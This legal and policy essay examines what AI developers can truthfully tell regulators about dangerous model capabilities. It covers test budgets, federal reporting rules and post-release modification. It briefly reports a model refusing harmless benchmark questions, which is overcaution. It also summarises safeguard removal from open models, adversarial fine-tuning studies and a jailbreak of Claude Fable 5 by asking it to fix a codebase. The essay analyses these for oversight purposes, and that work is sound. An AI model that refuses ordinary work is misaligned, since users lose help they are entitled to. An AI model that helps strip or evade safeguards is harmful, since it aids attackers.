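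Three hundred failures support the statement "With these instructions, tools and time limits, our testers had no success in 300 attempts." If the assumptions hold, the developer can add that the result is compatible with success rates of up to about 1 percent. The failures alone do not support "the model cannot do this", which a single verified success would disprove. In California, an officer who swore to "cannot" based on such a test would also risk falling under section 125 of the Penal Code, which covers unqualified statements that the speaker does not know to be true.

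### How far scores move with effort and resources

A developer decides how much effort to put into a test, and that choice can change the result. Kelly and colleagues varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. Under their strictest measure, a model solves a group of questions only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four attempts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 35.3 percent of the groups at low effort and 67.6 percent at its highest setting. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 8.0 percent at its minimal setting, with no reasoning, and 44.7 percent at high effort.

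The effect of more reasoning varies widely between tasks and models, which an average does not show. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, hardly changed overall. A developer therefore cannot test a model with little reasoning and then add a standard margin to estimate how it would score with more. The first version of SB 1047 required developers to leave a margin for safety, and these results suggest it would have been hard to say what margin was enough.

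Extra reasoning mostly made these models more consistent. Even at low effort, they nearly always got at least one of the 16 answers right. But the questions were easy, so this result doesn't show that effort is unimportant in safety tests, where the concern is whether anyone can get a dangerous answer at all. On a task at the edge of a model's abilities, more effort might turn no successes into a few.

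Anthropic's RNA puzzle comes closer to that case. The standard test allowed two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Anthropic also ran a version that allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and gave each model eight scored reports of attempts by an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, while its recent predecessors had improved on every measure except the accuracy of predictions over all the sequences. Anthropic changed the budget and the information together, so the experiment cannot show which helped, though a well-funded weapons team would have plenty of both.

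The resources models are given in a test can also change which one looks more dangerous. In a test of whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly, Mythos 5.1 scored highest of any model when working from reasoning alone. When Anthropic supplied data on related viruses and told the models to train their own prediction software, the older Claude Opus 5 slightly outscored it.

A change in the testing software can have a similar effect. Anthropic updated the software for a set of virology questions that include images so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the experts' average of 0.221. But with a threshold of 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it.

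The law treats a small test budget differently depending on the reason for it. A developer that stops after two hours to save money may be careless. If it stops because its staff believe that a 24-hour run would probably succeed, it comes close to willful blindness. The logs would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need the messages in which the staff discussed when to stop.

### One correct answer or sixteen

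The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96 to 98 percent of single attempts correctly, and each got at least one answer right in every group of 16. They averaged only 85.8 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best and hide how often it fails. The gap between the measures is real, but these figures exaggerate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong.

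Refusals also lower the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 percent of the attempts, although the questions were harmless, and those refusals alone cut its score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent. Even perfect scores have a margin of error, for the same reason as in the calculation about 300 failures. For a model that got at least one right answer in all 136 groups, the 95 percent interval runs from 97.3 to 100 percent.

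Which measure matters depends on how the attacker would use the model. A hacker who can practice on a copy of the target sees at once whether an attack has worked, and needs only one success. Someone following the model's instructions for growing a pathogen may not discover a mistake until the end. If the model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a procedure right only about 54 percent of the time. Unreliability gives some protection in that case, though less if an expert can catch the errors.

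A developer could mislead a regulator with accurate numbers. It might report that its model completed a full attack in only 5 percent of runs but omit that, when given 100 tries, the model succeeded at least once against almost every target. An official who took the 5 percent as a measure of danger would be badly misinformed. The developer would have committed no offense under a statute like the one in *Thompson*, which does not cover half-truths.

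### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. Its policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. Under level 2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Level 3 called for defenses against sophisticated non-state attackers.

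The policy required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, and also if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed level 3, but applied level 3 anyway, as it had been preparing to do. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protections, but the company expected an increasing risk that models in the near future would meet the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under level 2, so it was not applying level 3 to every new model.

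This policy treated not knowing what a model could do as a reason for caution. SB 1047's first version had a similar default, but it also rewarded developers for declaring a model safe before they had trained it.

The policy also let Anthropic speak truthfully about a model it did not fully understand. "We have not yet determined whether this model needs stronger protections" describes the company's own knowledge. The statement would be false if Anthropic had reached a conclusion and concealed it, and an investigator could look for evidence of that in minutes and messages. Later evidence that Opus 4 did or did not need those protections would not make the statement false. A law requiring the developer to declare the model either dangerous or safe would have forced it to guess.

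Some uncertainty always remains, so a developer can abuse such a sentence by writing "we cannot rule it out" about every model, which tells the regulator nothing. The statement is informative only if the developer also reports its tests, their results, and what it did because of its uncertainty. Anthropic's admission is more credible than a lawyer's disclaimer because it led to stronger safeguards, which were a burden on the company.

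### Claude Mythos 5.2: below a threshold that nobody can measure

Eighteen months later, the question was whether Anthropic's strongest model had reached a higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic released the model on November 9, 2026, in two forms, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2. It had made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 in September, and said that it held it "with some uncertainty".

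The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the new model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a 16-hour exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

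The teams also ran into operational problems that had more to do with particular products and tools and were not necessarily caused by the model. These problems make the low feasibility scores harder to interpret, because an outsider cannot tell how much of the shortfall would remain with better software, which is much easier to obtain than a better model.

Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2 and thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have brought it to that threshold, but doubted the method. Each new model does a little better than the last, and at some point somebody will work out how to get round the weaknesses that the judgment depends on. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," Mowshowitz wrote. The tests record how well particular teams used a model in a particular exercise, and somebody could find a new technique for using the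 same model before the next exercise.

Mowshowitz also asked what score would have been high enough to trigger the threshold. The estimate of working days saved had nearly doubled, but a reader still could not tell whether 30 days, or 100, would have changed the decision. Anthropic's answer, a reasonable one, is that fixed numbers have worked badly. Mythos 5.1 exceeded several of them, yet the experts were not persuaded that it could replace a specialist. But without a number or some other observable trigger, a regulator or court could not easily tell whether a developer had applied its threshold or quietly raised it.

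A developer can also change the wording of a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed CB-2 to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering no other route to a new weapon. A statement in November that a model was "below CB-2" therefore gave a narrower assurance than the same statement would have given in July. A regulator who accepts such statements should require the developer to attach the definition it used. Otherwise, the developer could keep its statement true by rewriting the definition.

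Anthropic restricted access to some of Mythos 5 and 5.1's biological research abilities even though it had placed both models below CB-2, much as it had protected Opus 4 without a finding. These restrictions limit the damage from a wrong judgment, but they don't change the legal question of what the company told people. If somebody finds a way in 2027 to make Mythos 5.2 do a leading specialist's work, Anthropic's statement that it judged the model to be below CB-2 will still be true, as long as its staff believed that in November. Whether the statement misled anyone would depend on the tests they had run by then and the results they left out.

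## What downstream users can add to a model after release

A developer's test results apply to the version it tested. After release, other people train the model further, connect it to tools and private data, run many copies together, or remove its safeguards. Some of them also know more about the subject they are working on than the testers did. Any of these can leave a truthful test report badly out of date. How soon the developer finds out depends largely on how it released the model.

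### Hosted services and public weights

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users send it requests. The developer can log requests and answers, see how many copies a customer is running, inspect the examples a customer uploads for fine-tuning, close accounts and improve its safeguards. It cannot see what a user does with an answer in a laboratory, or which other models the user consults.

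If the developer publishes the weights, users can run and modify the model on their own machines. The developer then has much less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It cannot recall the copies, and it learns about modified versions mainly when somebody publishes or describes them.

Most downstream use is ordinary business. Fortune (2026) gives three examples involving Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives it "lower-level work". Thinking Machines, another AI developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a new model. Moonshot could not learn anything about that new model by testing K2.5, however thoroughly.

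### Cheap improvements: the 2023 estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure improvements made to a finished model. It reviews the techniques and sorts them into five kinds: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, software that organizes the model's work (sometimes by dividing it among several copies), ways of choosing among many candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

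Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each gain into computing power. Suppose a model trained with computing power *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and would have needed *C′* to reach the same score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 answers to each math problem, and a second model, trained to check answers, picked the best. The pair outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Training the checker took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute.

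Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 0.01 percent would be $5,000. Some techniques made the model a hundred times more expensive to run, but that matters little to someone who needs only one answer.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, left out labor costs, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often specific to one kind of task, so a large gain in math did not mean an equally large gain on every task. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their own products, which may leave downstream users less to add.

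The small amount of compute needed still affects who is legally responsible. One percent of a 10^26-operation training run is a thirtieth of the fine-tuning limit in SB 1047's June 2024 amendments, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the kind of modified copies Davidson and colleagues had in mind.

One proposal is for developers to keep a "safety buffer" by applying protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. As with SB 1047's margin for safety, it is hard to decide how large the buffer should be.

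### Removing safeguards

A malicious user of an open model would first want to remove its safeguards. In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov reported removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, which would cost a few dollars to rent for that time. In 2025, OpenAI produced a version of its own open model that refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as the original on general tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

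Sometimes a user does not need to remove a model's safeguards to get help with hacking. British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not block help with offensive hacking or with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

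A refusal rate is therefore a very poor guide to what an open model will do for a determined user. The OpenAI model, as released, scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as its staff could make it. It tested that version, which it did not release, as well as the one it planned to publish.

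Wallace and colleagues assumed the adversary was a group with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The group could not train a comparable model from scratch. It would be far more capable than a hobbyist with a rented processor, but less capable than a government or a rival AI company.

OpenAI then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, on 264 practice challenges. It wanted to know whether either version reached the level that its safety policy calls High. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the two versions with open models from other companies and with o3, its own hosted model, which it had judged to be below High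 in both fields.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had built training data to address that weakness.

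The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, all the models failed every time unless they received hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches.

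Repeated attempts helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges at least once given 367 tries at each. An attacker could tolerate that many failures when searching public source code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. The company also argued that the release would add little to existing dangers, since another open model scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. It had not given the other models the same adversarial training, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of open releases could each add little and together reach a dangerous level.

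OpenAI's "worst case" is the worst result that one skilled team achieved with the methods it tried, so the true worst case is at least that bad and could be considerably worse. The team's training data was small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and its tools were basic. It did not try a system in which a lead model delegates work to others, though earlier research had found that such systems improve performance. It also did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

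Even so, the study is a good template for an honest statement to a regulator. OpenAI could say, "We spent this much trying to make the model dangerous, and it remained below High." That statement describes a test and a judgment, and investigators could check both against OpenAI's files. Later tools or techniques would not make it false.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: less hacking data, much more skill

Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot tried to limit later misuse by removing security-related material from two stages of training, while keeping general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had found that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as a by-product of general training.

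Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test. It gave the model a program, the program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, then allowed it three attempts to take control of the program. The scores come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
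| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but left it far more capable than K3. The statement "We removed cyberattack material from training" is accurate, but an official who read it without the scores might well conclude that the model could not hack. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model on three new simulated networks and found it comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. The released model was the first open-weight model to reach that level, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), though neither model completed the hardest network.

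The 81 percent applies to one version given three attempts per task, and later versions could exceed it. A downstream user could give the model more attempts or better tools, or train it on the kind of material Moonshot had removed. The 90.5 percent is a better indication of what such training might achieve, because it reflects what a close relative of the model learned from that material. But a user who added the material afterwards would be training the model in a different way, and the result might be lower or higher. OpenAI's experience suggests that filtering sometimes has little effect. The company roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without that reduction.

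K3's score of 33.3 percent may be the most troubling number in the table. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training. Another company with enough computing power could have tried something similar, starting from K3's public weights. A test report giving K3's score as 33.3 percent would have been correct, but further training without the cuts took the same base model to 90.5 percent.

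This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. The two companies used different tests, so the numbers are not comparable, but they also trained their models differently. OpenAI trained its model on a few hundred hacking challenges and found that general weaknesses held it back. Moonshot trained more broadly, across hundreds of fields, and may have fixed such weaknesses in the process. If so, a developer that tests only narrow, malicious fine-tuning could miss a larger danger from broad training by a company with no interest in hacking.

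### 153 novices in a laboratory

A model's usefulness also depends on the person using it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this in biology, a randomized trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modeled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Both groups had four hours of training in using such models.

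The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group than the other group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they designed after seeing the low completion rates, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

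So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete them. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. As with 300 failed attempts, finding no difference does not rule one out.

For the models of late 2026, this supports the general point that high scores on written biology tests do not translate directly into laboratory work by novices. Some of the obstacles may well persist. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Other obstacles seem less likely to last. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make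 far fewer such mistakes. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyze, which better training or a better product could change.

The trial therefore gives no upper limit for newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. It also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about the trained biologists in Anthropic's exercises. A developer that cited it in December 2026 to reassure an official about a new model would be citing a real result, but the official could reasonably assume that the developer also had some evidence about the new model. The citation would mislead the official if the developer had no such evidence, or had less reassuring results of its own.

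### Old ciphers and new abilities

Users can also discover a model's abilities without modifying it. In autumn 2026, non-specialists began solving historical ciphers with general-purpose models, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single blurry scan, taken from a 1969 French army journal, of a coded military briefing that one of Napoleon's generals had received in 1809. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours, tasks that different specialists normally handle.

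*GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), quotes an account of another user who contributed even less. This user only asked the model to try decrypting the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model picked a promising message, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, wrote software to test the guess, and found the key.

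The model's ability to break historical ciphers was latent, so a statement that it lacked this ability would have been false from the day of release. OpenAI could easily have foreseen that people would ask its model to break codes, and could have tested it on a sample of encrypted letters, though not on all of them.

Choosing the problem can take expertise. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, argues that groups of historians working with the newest models could now make numerous advances, which was not true a year earlier. Breen thinks the models do best on problems that experts have already identified, where the data is digital and a solution can be clearly proved or disproved. Ciphers fit that description because a wrong key usually produces gibberish. One reason the novices struggled may be that much laboratory biology doesn't fit it.

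### What a developer can foresee and test

Foreseeability is not enough of a test on its own, because a developer may foresee a kind of use without being able to measure its effect. The table lists separately whether the developer could foresee the use and whether it could measure the effect.

| Use after release | Can the developer foresee it? | Can the developer test it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the safeguards of an open model | Yes, with near certainty | Yes, by testing a version that does not refuse |
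| Adding common tools, more time or more attempts | Yes | Yes, up to a stated budget |
| Restoring material left out of training | Yes, since the developer left it out | Largely, by training a comparison version |
| Fine-tuning by a skilled, well-funded group | Yes | Partly; the result is a minimum |
| Use by experts, or by many copies working together | Yes, in general | Partly, with recruited experts and sample systems |
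| Broad retraining by another AI company | Yes, in general | Hardly; it could cost as much as a new model |
| Tools and techniques nobody has invented yet | Only that some will appear | No |
| A particular stranger's decision to attack | No | No |

A developer can reasonably be expected to test the first three before releasing a powerful open model, and to make a serious attempt at testing the fourth. None of them requires predicting a stranger's motives, and OpenAI and Moonshot have shown that companies can do this testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) endorses testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Since August 2025, developers of such models have had little excuse to report only on the version with its safeguards intact.

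A small company may be unable to spend millions of dollars attacking its own product, but removing refusals and adding common tools costs far less. If the company cannot afford the other tests, it can tell the regulator so. Writing "We did not test fine-tuning" is uncomfortable, but it is true, and the official then knows which risk is unmeasured.

For the lower half of the table, it is fair to demand that developers be candid about the limits of their tests. A developer should disclose the experts and budgets it used in testing, and any reason it has to expect large gains from further training. Punishing a developer because another company later retrained its model would make little sense unless the developer had misdescribed what it knew. EU rules also place some duties on the company that modifies the model.

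What counts as foreseeable also changes after release. A developer that hosts its model may see in its logs that customers are getting dangerous results. If it then repeats its original assurance, the logs could be used to prove that it knew the assurance was wrong. A developer that has published its weights has no such logs. It is more likely to be genuinely unaware of dangerous results, but it chose a form of release that would leave it unaware, and it cannot withdraw the model once it learns of them. That is a good reason to expect it to do more testing before release.

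## Reports to the US federal government on model tests

For about a year, American companies training the largest AI models had to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Biden imposed this requirement by executive order in October 2023, the Commerce Department began collecting reports in January 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Since June 2026, the government has instead invited developers to submit their models before release. Developers can decline, but if they accept, deliberately lying to federal officials is a crime under section 1001.

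### What the 2023 order required

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to demand information from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. These were broadly trained models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences.

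Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws and dangers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, a company had to report "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

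The order required developers to report test results, which they can know, and did not require anyone to certify that a model was safe. This avoided the main problem with SB 1047's certificates. But the interim rule covered only tests a company had already run. A developer that tested thoroughly and found something alarming had to tell the government, while one that had run no tests could truthfully report that it had no results.

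The order relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the president to require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress made clear that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

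Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. That reasoning fits the Act well. A test of whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen fits the Act less well, although Commerce said the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the danger.

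### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys of defense industries, sent a compulsory survey to AI developers on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

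Each quarter, a company would have had to email the Bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had a similar duty. The Bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects in the order, including red-team results. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, seven days to answer any follow-up questions, and 14 days to fix an incomplete filing. After reporting once, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

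The Bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The size of a training run determined whether a company had to report, so no company had to decide first whether its model was dangerous. Downstream users who fine-tuned a model with little compute would not have had to report.

The proposal was weaker on what a developer learned later. The Bureau said in its explanation that companies would have to report additions and changes to their earlier information, but the draft regulation required a quarterly notice only about large training runs and clusters. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability six months after release and planned no new run could arguably have confirmed that it had nothing to report. The draft's "Corrections" paragraph dealt with filings that the Bureau found incomplete. It gave developers no procedure for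 correcting an answer that was complete and sincere but wrong.

### Penalties for silence and for lies

The proposed section had no penalty clause of its own, but it would have joined the Bureau of Industry and Security's existing survey regulations, which require a "complete and adequate response". If a company doesn't provide one, the Bureau can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same maximum that section 705 sets. An official who willfully leaks a company's confidential answers faces the same penalties.

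None of these provisions mentions false answers. A prosecutor could argue that a false answer is inadequate, but the regulations use that word for answers that ignore the question's criteria or give totals in place of details, so a specific, well-organized lie might count as adequate. The natural charge would have been under Section 1001, which carries up to five years in prison, compared with one year for refusing to answer. The basic fines under either law would have been trivial for a large AI company. The subpoena and the risk of prison for an individual would have put more pressure on it.

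An official who answered honestly would have had reasonable protection. The Bureau's surveys typically have an authorized person certify that the answers are complete and correct "to the best of the person's knowledge". In a survey on medicines, the Bureau also told companies that it understood any forecasts to be speculative. With similar wording, an AI developer could have reported 300 failed attempts without guaranteeing that someone else's next attempt would also fail.

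The proposal was not yet final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of many rescissions in Executive Order 14148. The revocation did not affect section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which stays available while the Act is in force and for two years afterward. A later president could therefore order similar reports without a new law, though a developer might well challenge the order in court. Because the answers to the January 2024 survey are confidential, outsiders cannot compare them with what the companies later published.

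### Voluntary access since June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It applies to "covered frontier models", which officials are to identify with a classified test of hacking ability. The definition does not cover biological weapons, which were prominent in the 2023 order.

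The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not have imposed such a requirement through this order because it invokes no statute that would allow one, whereas the Biden order cited the Defense Production Act.

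*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a group led by the National Security Agency was to write the detailed framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The secrecy makes misstatements harder to catch, because an employee who hears a colleague mislead an official may not know what the company was asked to disclose under the framework, and a competitor or journalist won't know either.

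The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials may therefore be unable to test such a model before its public release.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: two accounts of a jailbreak

The administration also had ways to control models outside the order. On June 12, ten days after signing it, the administration sent Anthropic an export-control directive to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

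The government published neither the directive nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such notices about chip shipments to China, but never one this broad.

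Most of what the public knows about the government's view comes from Anthropic, the company it acted against. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details, but that the company understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning to officials apparently came from Amazon, and criticizes the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

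Anthropic did not deny that the method worked. It replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Both sides' statements could have been true. Officials may have cared that someone had bypassed the safeguards at all, while Anthropic cared about how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do.

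Anthropic also worded its claims about the safeguards fairly carefully. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking them. It also said that no tester had "yet" found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. These claims are about past tests, and the government could check part of them against its own records. Anthropic added that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

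Despite that caution, the models were unavailable for 19 days. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer. No agency had accused Anthropic of a false statement.

### Does the law reward candor or silence?

Suppose a developer's own testers see a model take control of a simulated company network before release, and an agency asks about the model's hacking abilities. The table compares the developer's choices under the 2024 proposal, had it taken effect, with its choices under a purely voluntary arrangement.

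| The developer's choice | 2024 proposal | Voluntary arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Subpoena; up to a year in prison if the refusal is willful | No offense |
| Reports only its reassuring tests | An incomplete answer, and possibly criminal concealment | Probably no offense, if every statement is true |
| Falsely denies that the test happened | Up to five years in prison under section 1001 | The same |
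| Reports the test in full | No offense | No offense, but the government may restrict the model |

The second row matters most because a compulsory question creates the duty to disclose that a concealment charge requires. When Congress or an agency makes reporting voluntary, it gives up the penalty for silence and much of the protection against half-truths. An agency could restore some of that protection by making companies sign an agreement to disclose all relevant results, but the terms of the current framework are secret.

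The law clearly favors telling the government the truth over lying, but it also favors saying very little over telling the whole truth. The threat of prosecution for lying is real, since federal prosecutors have charged a robotaxi company and an aircraft maker over what they told safety regulators. An honest developer has little to fear from section 1001 itself, which does not punish sincere mistakes. But an honest answer can still lead to an investigation, a leak or an order like the one in June, and silence carries none of the criminal risk.

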